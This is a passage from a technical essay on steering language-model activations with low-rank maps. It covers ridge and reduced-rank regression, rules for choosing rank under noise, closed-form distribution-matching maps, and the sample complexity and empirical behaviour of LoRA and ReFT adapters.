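Suppose s² is 900 along 10 of the 99 directions and 10 along the other 89. With λ = 100, the factors are 0.90 and 0.09. The variance of a map with no rank limit falls from 4,055σ² to about 362σ² per example. In the 89 weak directions, the variance of each coefficient falls by a factor of 121. This helps when a new prompt lies far out along a direction in which the examples hardly varied, because least squares would give that prompt a large and mostly random push. Ridge also adds bias, because it removes 91% of any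 true effect in the weak directions.

Ridge regression gives no information about directions outside the span of the training examples because, as *A Ranking Approach to Genomic Selection* explains, its coefficients are always a linear combination of those examples. This also means the fit requires inverting an n × n matrix instead of a d × d one. With 100 examples and 4,096 coordinates, that takes very little time on an ordinary computer.

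The ridge penalty restrains how the map responds to the activation, and the rank limit restricts the directions in which the map can push. *Higher Order Reduced Rank Regression* (2025) credits the combination to Mukherjee and Zhu. Wu and Pillow describe it as the ordinary algorithm with ridge coefficients in place of the least-squares ones. Their printed formula uses the leading eigenvectors of B̂ᵀXᵀXB̂, but the exact minimiser of the penalised error uses those of B̂ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)B̂. The ordinary algorithm gives the exact version if one adds the d rows of √λ·I to X and d rows of zeros to Δ. Either way, the fitted values no longer reproduce the differences exactly, so X again influences the choice of directions.

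Wu and Pillow tested the combination on simulated data with 50 inputs, 50 outputs and a true rank of 2, and the ridge penalty greatly reduced the error when there were few samples. They also predicted the activity of 37 neurons in one visual area of a monkey's brain from 111 neurons in another. On held-out data, the version with ridge did better at every rank from 1 to 10. Prediction was best at rank 4 without ridge but kept improving up to rank 7 with it. They chose the penalty using the same held-out error, which slightly favours ridge. Still, the difference in rank suggests that a low best rank may mean the sample is too noisy to reveal the remaining directions.

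*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) applied the combination to language models' internal vectors to predict brain activity in people listening to speech. For each rank, it found the input directions the map uses, refitted a ridge regression using only those directions, and scored the predictions on held-out recordings. This procedure is also useful for steering because it evaluates each rank on data not used in the fit.

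Ridge alone can be the better choice. *Adaptive Estimation in Multivariate Response Regression with Hidden Variables* (2020) shows that ridge can predict much better than a rank limit when the true coefficients are small overall, and in its simulations ridge was also more robust to noise. A rank limit is most useful when a few strong directions account for most of the change. If the change is spread across many weak directions, a rank limit discards a lot of signal, whereas ridge keeps a little of each direction.

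### Vector responses and scalar labels

A contrastive pair provides far more information about a map than a single label does. With d = 4,096, 100 pairs supply 409,600 output numbers. Bunea and colleagues count the data this way when they rewrite the regression as one with n × d scalar observations. If the developer had only a grade for each example, such as a judge's rating of how sycophantic the reply was, 100 examples would supply 100 numbers.

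A rank-1 matrix has 8,191 free parameters and a rank-8 matrix has 65,472. Without further assumptions, a developer would need about that many grades to determine the matrix, even if every grade were an exact linear measurement of it.

Vector responses reduce the number of pairs needed, but not by a factor of d. If the map is rank-1 and the pairs have no noise, one pair determines the direction of the push. Each further pair adds only one equation for how the size of the push depends on the activation. That dependence involves d unknown numbers, so determining the whole matrix still takes about d pairs.

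The advantage of pairs over scalar grades grows when activations vary in only k directions, because k pairs are then enough to fit a map of any rank. With k = 50, about 50 pairs would be enough, plus one for the mean shift. Fitting the map from scalar grades would still require learning its output directions in all 4,096 coordinates, which would take 4,145 grades for the rank-1 map and 33,104 for the rank-8 map.

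Noise raises all of these numbers, and the noise in the d coordinates of one difference isn't independent, although the theorem assumes it is. Suppose one direction has 100 times the average noise variance, perhaps because it encodes the length of the reply. With 100 pairs, the noise along it has a total squared size of about 9,900σ², well above the 5,469σ² expected for the strongest direction of evenly spread noise. The method may then use its first rank to fit reply length.

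Wu and Pillow correct for this with a version of reduced-rank regression that gives less weight to noisy outputs. It worked very well in simulations with 1,000 samples and 50 outputs. On the monkey data it helped less than ridge did, possibly because the noise covariance was hard to estimate. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, an unregularised fit leaves no residuals from which to estimate that covariance.

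Grades do have one advantage, which is that they measure the behaviour itself. A vector response only measures how the activation changed.

### Closed-form maps used for steering

Regression needs paired examples, but developers often have two unmatched collections, such as toxic and harmless comments from different people. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, match the distributions of the two collections instead. They prove that, of the affine maps that give the unwanted activations the same mean as the wanted ones, the one that changes the activations least adds the difference between the means. This justifies steering vectors when matching the mean is the only goal.

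If the map also has to match the covariance, the smallest change is

h → μ₂ + M(h − μ₁), where M = Σ₁^(−1/2)(Σ₁^(1/2)Σ₂Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2)Σ₁^(−1/2).

Here μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of the unwanted activations, and μ₂ and Σ₂ are those of the wanted ones. In one dimension, M is the standard deviation of the wanted activations divided by that of the unwanted ones. If unwanted activations have mean 3 and variance 4, and wanted ones have mean 0 and variance 1, the map sends h to 0.5(h − 3).

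The formula assumes that both covariance matrices have full rank. At d = 4,096, this requires at least 4,097 examples of each kind, and many more for an accurate inverse. In one experiment with Llama 2 7B, Singh and colleagues first reduced the activations to 768 dimensions, which lowers the minimum to 769. With 100 examples, a developer would have to apply shrinkage to the covariance estimates or use a much smaller subspace.

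Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, derive a map that is the identity plus a low-rank change. It replaces one concept with another, such as toxicity with helpfulness, while disturbing the activations as little as possible. Let a be the covariance between the activation and a label for the first concept, b the same for the second, and Σ the covariance of all activations. For a single pair of concepts, their formula simplifies to

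h → h + β(b − a) · aᵀΣ⁻¹(h − x̄)/(aᵀΣ⁻¹a),

where x̄ is now the mean of all activations and β is the strength. The change has rank 1. It reads the activation along Σ⁻¹a, which is the direction of Fisher's discriminant for the first concept, and pushes along b − a, which combines plain differences of means. The map thus uses the covariance for detecting the concept but not for choosing the direction of the push. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that good probes and good steering vectors point in different directions.

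Gaintseva and colleagues estimated a and b from 1,000 samples and Σ from 50,000. The larger sample doesn't need concept labels, so fitting the map takes less labelled data than the total suggests. At d = 4,096, though, 50,000 samples is still only about 12 per coordinate.

*ConTrans* (2024) uses 2,000 sentences to fit a full least-squares map between the hidden states of two models, so that a concept vector from one can steer the other. The closed-form solution generally worked better than gradient descent on the same error. The sentences need no behaviour labels, so a full matrix is more practical here than when the examples must show a rare behaviour.

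### Whether matching activations changes behaviour

All of these maps are fitted to activations, on the assumption that the right activations will produce the right behaviour. Reduced-rank regression ranks directions by how much predictable variation they explain, which may not match how much they affect behaviour. Suppose one direction has a typical push of 3 and changes the behaviour score by 0.1 per unit, while another has a typical push of 2 and changes it by 1 per unit. At rank 1, the method compares the squared pushes, 9 and 4, and keeps the first direction. That direction changes the score by 0.3, while the one it drops would have changed it by 2.

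Tang, Tan and Han (2026), in *Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning*, analyse a similar problem in representation learning, where a method keeps the directions that two views of the same data share most strongly. They prove that the method loses nothing if later tasks depend mainly on those directions, but otherwise can lose most of the useful signal. In a synthetic test, it lost 85.8% of the best achievable gain, and a correction that used 2,000 labelled tasks reduced the loss to 0.3%. By analogy, a developer could weight the outputs of the regression by their effect on behaviour, but would need behavioural data to estimate the weights.

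A map can also match activations either by predicting each one or by reproducing their variance. Suppose that x and y each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Regression multiplies an activation's distance from the mean by 0.6, because that gives the best prediction of y. The steered activations then have a variance of 0.36, and some of the differences between prompts are lost. Matching the variance multiplies the distance by 1, which preserves the spread but predicts each individual y less well. The two maps would still differ with more data, and activation error alone is not enough to determine which one steers better.

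In Singh and colleagues' experiments on toxic text, matching both means and covariances reduced toxicity more than matching means alone. They steered GPT-2 large, generated 25 continuations for each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. These scores averaged 0.39 without steering, 0.33 after matching means and 0.29 after matching covariances too. The proportion of toxic output was 25%, 16% and 9% respectively. However, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose from 24.7 without steering to 28.0 with means matched and 30.7 with both matched. The best competing method reduced toxic output to 2% at a perplexity of 27.2, though the competing methods needed fine-tuning or extra gradient computation. Singh and colleagues suggest that their maps fell short partly because they fitted them to the last token of complete sentences but applied them at every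 step of generation.

MidSteer also had encouraging results in Llama 2 7B Chat, where it lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left the helpfulness score at 0.117. Ordinary steering at the same nominal strength raised toxicity slightly, to 0.380, and cut the score for preserving unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11. But the ordinary steering tested here subtracts a multiple of the activation's component along the steering vector, so it is already a rank-1 map. The comparison therefore supports using the covariance, but it doesn't show that a map beats a constant shift.

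Xenos and colleagues compared an affine map, Linear-AcT, with the mean difference. Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each coordinate separately so that the coordinate's distribution matches the target's. The scores below, out of 100, measure how strongly the text expresses the target, counting only settings that kept the text fluent and relevant.

| Target | Model | Mean difference | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
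| Emotion | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Emotion | Qwen3 8B | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| Emotion | Gemma 2 9B | 78.9 | 51.6 |
| Personality | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 82.9 |
| Personality | Qwen3 8B | 77.2 | 81.6 |
| Personality | Gemma 2 9B | 77.2 | 76.7 |

Matching more of the distribution made steering worse for emotions in all three models, but better for personality in two of them. Linear-AcT also edits several layers while the mean difference edits one, so the form of the map may not be the only cause of these results. Neither this experiment nor the two on toxicity fits a rank-limited regression to contrastive pairs. A test of this method would fit maps of rank 0, 1, 2 and so on to the same pairs at the same layer, then compare how they change behaviour when their side effects are equal.

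## Choosing the rank from the data

With 100 pairs, the best version of the four-direction map in the last section had rank 2. That calculation used the true sizes of the pushes, which a developer doesn't know. The developer sees only the singular values of the fitted changes, and noise inflates all of them.

### What noise does to singular values

Suppose the centred differences contain no signal, only independent noise of variance σ² in each of 4,096 coordinates. Each difference then has a length of about 64σ, and any two are nearly perpendicular, so a matrix of a hundred of them has singular values close to 64σ. The small overlaps between the vectors spread these values from about σ(√d − √q) to σ(√d + √q), where q is again the rank of the inputs. With d = 4,096 and q = 99, the range is 54σ to 74σ, and its upper end is the noise edge.

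The noise from all the pairs would have a total size of only about 10σ along a direction chosen in advance. The decomposition reaches 74σ because it uses the data to find the direction along which this sample's noise is largest.

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, study a low-rank signal plus independent noise of equal variance in every entry. In the limit of large matrices, their model implies that a true singular value s shows up in the data as ŝ, where

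ŝ² ≈ s² + (d + q)σ² + dqσ⁴/s²,

as long as s is above (dq)^(1/4)σ, which is about 25σ here. At s = 25σ the formula gives 74σ, exactly the noise edge. A weaker direction leaves no visible trace. The largest singular value stays at the edge, and the direction that goes with it is essentially random. For 100 pairs, s = 25σ corresponds to an average squared push of about 6.4σ² per example.

Gavish and Donoho show that, for square matrices, when a direction falls below this limit, even the best rescaling of the singular values does no better than setting the direction to zero. Outside information can still make such a direction recoverable by lowering the limit. If activations vary in only ten known directions, projecting onto them cuts q to 10 and the limit to about 14σ. If a related behaviour already suggests a direction, the developer can test that one alone, against noise of 10σ instead of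 74σ.

### Three rules

The rank selection criterion of Bunea and colleagues charges a fixed price μ for each direction. It minimises

‖Δ − XB‖² + μ · rank(B).

Including a direction with singular value ŝ lowers the squared error by ŝ², so the criterion keeps the directions with ŝ > √μ. In theory μ should be slightly larger than σ²(√d + √q)², the square of the noise edge. In their simulations they used μ = 2σ²(d + q), with σ² estimated, because a constant of 2 worked best. Bunea and colleagues later used a stricter cut-off, √2 σ(√d + √q).

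They prove that the criterion finds the true rank with high probability if the weakest direction has a true singular value above 2√μ. With 100 pairs, that means at least 148σ, or an average squared push of about 219σ² per example, so the guarantee covers only very strong directions. For weaker signals, the criterion estimates what they call the effective rank, the number of directions that stand out from the noise.

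Gavish and Donoho instead ask which cut-off gives the smallest error. With β = q/d, they keep the directions with ŝ > λ(β)√d σ, where

λ(β) = √(2(β + 1) + 8β/(β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1))).

For a square matrix, λ is 4/√3, or about 2.31. This cut-off lies above the noise edge because a direction whose singular value is only just above the edge points too far from the true one. With 100 pairs, keeping a direction whose true singular value is just above 25σ causes almost ten times as much error as dropping it. Gavish and Donoho prove that, in the large-matrix limit, no other fixed cut-off gives a lower error, and neither does truncating at the true rank.

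The third rule penalises the nuclear norm ‖B‖∗, which is the sum of the singular values of B, instead of the rank. It minimises

‖Δ − XB‖² + 2τ‖B‖∗.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and scaled to unit length, the solution subtracts τ from every singular value and sets any negative results to zero. Penalising the fitted changes XB instead of B gives the same kind of solution for any inputs. According to Gavish and Donoho, the best τ is the noise edge. A higher τ is unnecessary because a direction just above the edge enters the map with a size close to zero.

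The nuclear norm is better for estimating a map than for finding its rank. In a simulation by Bunea and colleagues with a true rank of 10, the nuclear norm penalty that gave the lowest error did not give the right rank. With the rank selection criterion, the same setting gave both the lowest error and the right rank.

### The rules applied to 100 pairs

With d = 4,096 and q = 99, the rank selection criterion has a cut-off of √(2 × 4,195)σ, or about 92σ, and its stricter version has a cut-off of about 105σ. For Gavish and Donoho's rule, β is 0.024 and λ is 1.46, which gives a cut-off of about 94σ.

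To compare the rules, take the four-direction map from the last section and add a fifth direction, so that the average squared pushes are 120σ², 60σ², 44σ², 20σ² and 5σ². The large-matrix formulas then predict these singular values:

| Average squared push | True singular value | Observed | Cosine of estimated and true push direction | After the nuclear norm | After the best shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
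| 120σ² | 110σ | 127σ | 0.86 | 53σ | 94σ |
| 60σ² | 77σ | 101σ | 0.77 | 27σ | 59σ |
| 44σ² | 66σ | 93σ | 0.71 | 19σ | 46σ |
| 20σ² | 45σ | 80σ | 0.54 | 6σ | 22σ |
| 5σ² | 22σ | 74σ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column replaces each singular value above the edge with

√((ŝ² − (d + q)σ²)² − 4dqσ⁴)/ŝ,

which minimises the error in this model. For square matrices it reduces to the formula that Gavish and Donoho give.

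| Rule | Cut-off | Rank | Error per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything above the noise edge | 74σ | 4 | 185σ² |
| Rank selection criterion | 92σ | 3 | 157σ² |
| Gavish and Donoho's threshold | 94σ | 2 | 156σ² |
| Stricter rank selection criterion | 105σ | 1 | 172σ² |
| Nuclear norm | subtract 74σ | 4 | 136σ² |
| Best shrinkage | 74σ | 4 | 100σ² |

These errors exclude the error of the mean shift, which is the same for every rule. The four cut-offs give four different ranks, but ranks 2 and 3 have almost the same error. Shrinking the singular values helps more than choosing the right rank, because it keeps the weaker directions at reduced weight.

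The nuclear norm does well here because the signals are weak. It does worse than a good cut-off when signals are strong, because it subtracts 74σ even from directions the data determine precisely. For square matrices, the worst-case error per direction is 2dσ² for the best shrinkage, 3dσ² for Gavish and Donoho's cut-off and 6dσ² for the nuclear norm.

All of these rules need σ, which an exact fit can't provide. Gavish and Donoho use the median singular value instead. If only a few of the 99 singular values contain signal, the median reflects the noise. At these dimensions, their cut-off is about 1.47 times the median.

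Choosing the rank by share of variance works badly with this much noise. In the example, the four visible directions account for less than 10% of the total variance, so explaining 90% of it would require keeping more than 80 directions.

### When the noise is uneven

These formulas assume equal, independent noise in every coordinate, which activations don't have. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) warn that a few outlier dimensions can dominate what a transformer computes.

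Suppose ten of the 4,096 coordinates have 100 times the noise variance of the others. Even with no signal, they produce about ten singular values between roughly 94σ and 146σ, where σ² is the noise variance of the other coordinates. A cut-off of 92σ or 94σ would keep nearly all of these, and the map would push along directions that are pure noise. Estimating σ from the median singular value doesn't help much, because ten large values among 99 barely change the median and so barely raise the cut-off.

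One remedy is whitening, which rescales the differences so that the noise is equal in every direction. The developer multiplies each difference by the inverse square root of the noise covariance, chooses the rank, and then reverses the rescaling. But if the developer estimates the covariance from the same 100 differences, all 99 singular values come out equal and can't be used to choose a rank. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is safer. With 100 pairs, each standard deviation has a sampling error of only about 7%, and this step removes the outlier coordinates in the example. However, it doesn't remove correlated noise, and it shrinks coordinates that vary a lot because they contain signal.

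A second remedy is to measure the noise edge instead of calculating it. Shuffling the pairing of activations and differences breaks any real link between them but leaves each difference intact, including its outlier coordinates and correlations:

1. Fit the map and record its singular values in decreasing order.
2. Randomly reassign the differences, so that most activations get another pair's difference. Refit and record the singular values again.
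3. Repeat this a few hundred times. For each k, find the 95th percentile of the k-th shuffled singular value.
4. Starting with the largest, keep directions until one fails to exceed its percentile.

*Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Generalized Stein's Lemma* (Tian, 2026) uses this kind of test for general regression problems, on a matrix of products between inputs and outputs. Tian's version always keeps at least one direction. For steering, the test should also allow rank 0, which is the plain steering vector.

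Shuffling fails if the map fits the differences exactly. The fitted changes are then the differences themselves, and reordering the rows of a matrix doesn't alter its singular values, so every shuffled value would equal the observed one. A developer with fewer pairs than coordinates therefore has to add a ridge penalty, or reduce the activations to a few leading components, before running the test. If pairs share templates, the shuffling should stay within each template, so that a quirk of the template doesn't count as a link.

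Random sign flips are an alternative when the noise is symmetric around zero. Flipping the signs of whole differences and averaging them shows how long the mean difference would be without a common direction. This tests the steering vector itself. These flips don't change the singular values of the matrix of differences, so using them to test the rank also requires a ridge fit or fewer inputs.

Flipping the sign of each entry separately breaks up a low-rank pattern, even without a regression, and preserves the noise variance of each coordinate. But it also destroys correlations between coordinates, so the resulting threshold is too low if the real noise is correlated.

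These tests work best after rescaling. In the example with ten noisy coordinates, entry-by-entry flips without rescaling would raise the first threshold to about 146σ. The largest observed value would be noise of about the same size, so the test would usually stop at rank 0 and miss a real direction at 127σ.

### Stability under resampling

The bootstrap tests whether the chosen directions would survive a change of sample. The developer draws n pairs with replacement, refits the map and records the projection P onto its r push directions, then repeats the whole procedure many times. For two resamples b and b′, the agreement is

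tr(P_b P_b′)/r,

the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. It is 1 for identical subspaces and about r/d for random ones. Computing it for several values of r shows where additional directions stop being reproducible. Comparing whole subspaces matters because two directions of similar strength can mix with each other from one resample to the next while the plane they span stays the same.

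Saha and colleagues use this score in Neural FOXP2, a steering method that makes Hindi or Spanish the default language of Llama 3 8B. They compare activations on texts with the same meaning in English and the target language and decompose the differences at each layer. The median agreement between resamples was 0.91 for the full method and 0.22 for an edit to randomly chosen features.

They use stability to choose layers, but they choose the rank from two summaries of the singular values. The first is the effective rank, here meaning the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values, scaled to sum to 1. The second is the position of the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values. They take the smaller. In the five-direction example, the effective rank would be about 95 and the largest ratio would be at position 1, so their rule would choose rank 1. Language differences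 are probably much less noisy than this example, since the language vectors in earlier experiments converged quickly.

A high bootstrap score is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two resamples share about 40% of the original pairs. An outlier coordinate can also look very stable, since it dominates every resample.

A low score isn't always a reason to drop a direction, either. In the example, the estimate of the strongest direction has a cosine of 0.86 with the true direction. Estimates from two separate samples of 100 pairs would have an average squared cosine of only about 0.55 with each other, yet including this direction lowers the error from 249σ² to 172σ².

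### Cross-validation with few templates

Cross-validation avoids most of these assumptions. The developer fits maps of rank 0, 1, 2 and so on to part of the data and compares how well they predict the differences in the rest. This doesn't require σ, and it tests the map on new activations. Bunea and colleagues mention it as an alternative way to set their cut-off.

If pairs share templates, the folds should hold out whole templates. Otherwise, the same template appears in both training and test data, and a direction that captures only its wording seems to predict well. The procedure would then tend to choose too high a rank.

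The drawback is that five templates give only five comparisons, no matter how many questions each one covers. The table shows invented prediction errors, scaled so that the plain steering vector's average error is 1.

| Rank | Template A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
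| 3 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Rank 3 has the lowest mean. The one-standard-error rule, a common safeguard against overfitting, picks the smallest rank whose mean is within one standard error of the lowest. The standard error of the rank-3 mean is 0.07, so any mean up to 0.91 qualifies, and the rule picks rank 1.

Most of that standard error comes from some templates being harder than others, which affects every rank alike, so it is more informative to subtract the rank-3 error from the other ranks' errors on each template. Rank 2 is worse than rank 3 by 0.010 on average, with a standard error of 0.008, so the rule keeps rank 3. Rank 1 is worse by 0.060, with a standard error of 0.014. Without template C, the gap between ranks 2 and 3 falls to 0.005, less than its standard error, and the rule selects rank 2.

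The same small dataset can thus justify rank 1, 2 or 3. Repeating the selection with each template left out in turn shows how unstable the choice is. This instability often matters little, because the choice is least stable when two ranks predict about equally well. The data in this table clearly favour a map over the plain steering vector, and the paired comparison clearly favours rank 2 or 3 over rank 1.

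### How far off estimated ranks can be

Tian's experiments show much larger errors. In simulations with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, an older method called sliced inverse regression always chose the maximum rank of 10 when the inputs had heavy tails, whether the true rank was 1, 3 or 5. When the true rank was 1, a cross-validated method was off by 0.3 on average for Gaussian inputs and by more than 3 for heavy-tailed inputs.

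Tian also predicted 16 electrical properties of mouse neurons from the activity of 100 genes. An earlier reduced-rank regression analysis had put the rank at about 10. When 10% of the training data (roughly 73 to 97 neurons) was labelled, two cross-validated methods gave average ranks of about 3 and 4.5, and two other methods gave 12, the highest rank allowed. Tian's own kernel-based methods gave about 9 to 10.

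The true rank of these data is unknown, but Tian expects it to be below 10, because a nonlinear model can need fewer directions than a linear one. Too few labels can't be the only cause of the disagreement, because the two cross-validated methods still chose ranks of only about 3 and 6 when half of the training data was labelled.

These low ranks worsened the predictions only modestly. With 10% of the data labelled, the cross-validated methods' test errors were 5% to 6% higher at the ranks they chose than at rank 10. With half labelled, they were 7% to 9% higher, which fits the theory that weaker directions become worth including as the sample grows.

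## Low-rank interventions trained by gradient descent

Developers usually train LoRA and ReFT with a loss on the model's outputs, whereas with regression they fit a map to activations and hope that the behaviour will follow. The training data are prompts with the wanted completions, and the loss is low when the model gives those completions a high probability. Gradient descent changes the intervention in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Steering vectors can be trained in the same way.

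### What training on outputs changes

The gradient passes back through all the later layers, so training selects directions by their effect on the output. This largely avoids a problem with reduced-rank regression, which can use its first rank to fit a large change in the activations that barely affects behaviour.

The loss is still only a proxy for the behaviour. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) trained rank-1 LoRA and ReFT adapters on eleven tasks, using ten completions per task. For one task, answering harmful requests, the completions contained only the opening words of an answer. The unsteered models complied with 2% to 14% of the requests and those with adapters with at most 2%, probably because the adapters learned to produce little beyond an opening.

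Training on outputs also has no closed-form solution. A low-rank change is a product of two factors, and the later layers are nonlinear, so the result depends on the starting point, step size and stopping time. Each of these limits the complexity of the intervention, as the rank does.

### Early stopping and norm limits

For ordinary least squares, the effect of stopping early can be calculated exactly. Suppose gradient descent starts from zero with step size η and minimises half the squared error. If the examples' components along an input direction have a total squared size of s², then after t steps the coefficients for that direction have reached a fraction

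1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ

of their least-squares values. The ridge factor, s²/(s² + λ), behaves similarly when λ is about 1/(ηt). The table uses the earlier ridge example, with s² = 900 along 10 directions and s² = 10 along the other 89, and a step size of 0.001.

| Fit | Factor, strong directions | Factor, weak directions | Sum over all 99 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.00 | 0.10 | 18.5 |
| 100 steps | 1.00 | 0.63 | 66.4 |
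| 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.0 |
| Ridge, λ = 100 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 17.1 |

The last column gives the effective number of input directions in use, which rises from 18.5 to 99 as training continues, although the number of parameters stays the same. The formula doesn't hold exactly for an adapter inside a language model, but the same effect should occur there, with short training learning the strong patterns and little of the noise in the weak ones.

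Hsu and colleagues trained their adapters for at most eight updates, with ten examples in each batch and at most eight passes through the data. Training stopped at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on ten validation examples. Their optimiser, AdamW, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per update, so at rank 1 no parameter could move much further than 0.024 from its starting value.

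A penalty on the size of the parameters also limits a low-rank change BA. The smallest value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) over all ways of factoring the change is the nuclear norm of BA. Penalising the squared size of both factors therefore amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on the change, which can remove directions that the rank limit would allow. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, has a similar effect if it is strong enough.

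### The rd/n rate for LoRA

Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, analyses how many examples LoRA needs. The analysis covers one d × d weight matrix and a model with a single number as its output. It makes four assumptions:

- The loss is bounded and doesn't change too abruptly with the output.
- The inputs have bounded length.
- An adapter of rank r* achieves the lowest loss that any change to the matrix could achieve.
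- Near that best adapter, the loss rises in proportion to the squared distance from it.

Suppose the adapter's rank r is at least r*, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss on n examples. With high probability, the loss on new data then exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant times

rd log(n)/n,

plus a smaller term. This is the familiar ratio of free parameters to examples, with an extra logarithm that Arunan J suspects a sharper proof would remove.

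The third assumption rules out approximation error. The fourth is doubtful for language models, because it fails if some change to the weights leaves the outputs the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about steering vectors suggests that such changes are common. Without this assumption, the proof gives only a bound of √(rd log(n)/n), so halving the bound takes about four times as many examples instead of about twice as many.

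The constant also makes the bound useless for planning. Even if every other quantity in the constant equals 1, the constant is 32,768. At d = 4,096 and rank 1, it would then take about 2.9 billion examples to bring the bound below 1.

Arunan J also states a lower bound, but as worded it conflicts with another theorem in the same paper. According to the bound, when the true change has rank r*, no method that outputs a matrix of rank at most r can guarantee an error below a constant times rd/n. The other theorem gives a method whose error is about r*d/n for every r above r*. If r* is 1 and r is 64, the lower bound is a constant times 64d/n, but the method's error is about d/n.

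The lower bound as worded must be wrong. A method that may return a rank-64 matrix can also return a rank-1 matrix, so allowing more rank can't make the best achievable error worse. The mistake is in the proof, which builds its hard cases from matrices of rank r and so covers only r = r*, where r* is the rank of the true change. The defensible lower bound is of order r*dσ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. This agrees with the classical bound of Negahban and Wainwright for the same regression model, as Arunan J restates it, and with the order that Bunea and colleagues give for reduced-rank regression.

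### The claimed penalty for excess rank

Arunan J concludes that if training only minimises the loss, a rank r above r* "strictly hurts", and that the error grows in proportion to r. But the proof covers a simpler method, which forms a noisy estimate of the whole matrix and keeps its r largest singular values. This method always uses all r directions, so it fills any beyond r* with noise.

In a simulation with a 64 × 64 matrix of true rank 4 and 2,000 examples, this method's excess loss was 0.33 when the allowed rank was 4 and 1.83 when it was 32. With a nuclear-norm penalty, the excess loss was 0.27 at every allowed rank from 4 upwards. LoRA trained for a limited number of steps could behave like either method, because it doesn't have to use every direction its rank allows.

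Arunan J then trained 168 real adapters for two small text models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, using 500 training examples, eight ranks and seven random seeds per rank. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to detect whether two sentences are paraphrases. The table gives the average validation loss.

| Rank | DistilBERT, sentiment | DistilBERT, paraphrase | RoBERTa, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
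| 1 | 0.403 | 0.601 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.397 | 0.600 | 0.353 |
| 4 | 0.389 | 0.607 | 0.312 |
| 8 | 0.385 | 0.584 | 0.326 |
| 16 | 0.386 | 0.636 | 0.299 |
| 32 | 0.400 | 0.574 | 0.271 |
| 64 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.319 |
| 128 | 0.519 | 0.637 | 0.642 |

Rank 128 was clearly worse than the best rank on both sentiment tasks. On each task it did worse with all seven paired seeds, so the permutation test gave p = 0.016, the lowest value possible with seven pairs. The difference on the paraphrase task was not statistically significant.

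These results don't fit the predicted growth with rank r well. DistilBERT's adapters have 18,432 parameters at rank 1 and 1,179,648 at rank 64, yet the sentiment loss is 0.403 at both. Nearly all of the deterioration occurs between ranks 64 and 128.

A learning rate that was too high for the largest adapters could explain this sudden jump. Arunan J used the same learning rate at every rank and didn't scale the adapter's output down as the rank grew. In the first update, the r parts of a rank-r adapter all push the output in a similar direction, so the output changes up to 128 times as much at rank 128 as at rank 1. Training may then become unstable. The losses at rank 128 varied four to seven times as much between seeds as at the best rank, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 64.8%. Tuning the learning rate separately for each rank would show how much of the penalty comes from estimation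 error.

### Rank and accuracy in language models

Hsu and colleagues found that a higher rank did not consistently help or hurt. The table gives the percentage of successful responses, averaged over ten tasks such as translating a quotation or reasoning step by step without being told to. It excludes the harmful requests.

| Method and rank | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mean |
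|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT, rank 1 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 84.9 | 75.1 |
| ReFT, rank 4 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| ReFT, rank 8 | 56.8 | 80.1 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 68.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 62.4 | 78.8 | 82.9 | 77.9 | 75.5 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 67.9 | 84.2 | 76.4 | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 63.4 | 79.0 | 83.3 | 76.3 | 75.5 |

LoRA had the same mean at ranks 1 and 8. ReFT lost about 20 points in the 70B model but gained a few in Qwen. Random seeds probably don't explain changes of that size, since the standard deviation between seeds at rank 1 was at most 1.7 points. The learning rate might explain them. Hsu and colleagues cut it to a third for ranks 4 and 8 after finding that higher ranks needed smaller steps, so the larger adapters may not have finished learning in only eight updates.

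Side effects did not grow consistently with rank either. When the training task was to refuse toxic requests, rank-1 ReFT lowered average accuracy across all eleven tasks by 27 points, and rank 8 lowered it by 13. When the training task was step-by-step reasoning, average accuracy fell by about 7 points at both ranks. The lower learning rate could again have limited the side effects of the larger adapters.

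The amount of data made a bigger difference. Going from 10 to 100 completions at rank 1 raised the average over all eleven tasks from 69% to 85% for LoRA and from 68% to 82% for ReFT. With 450 completions, LoRA fell back to 81% and ReFT stayed at 82%. The runs with 100 completions also allowed up to 80 updates instead of 8, so some of the gain over 10 completions may come from longer training.

Hsu and colleagues' own method, CLAS, reduces what the completions have to teach. It replaces an activation h with

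h + (c·h + b)d,

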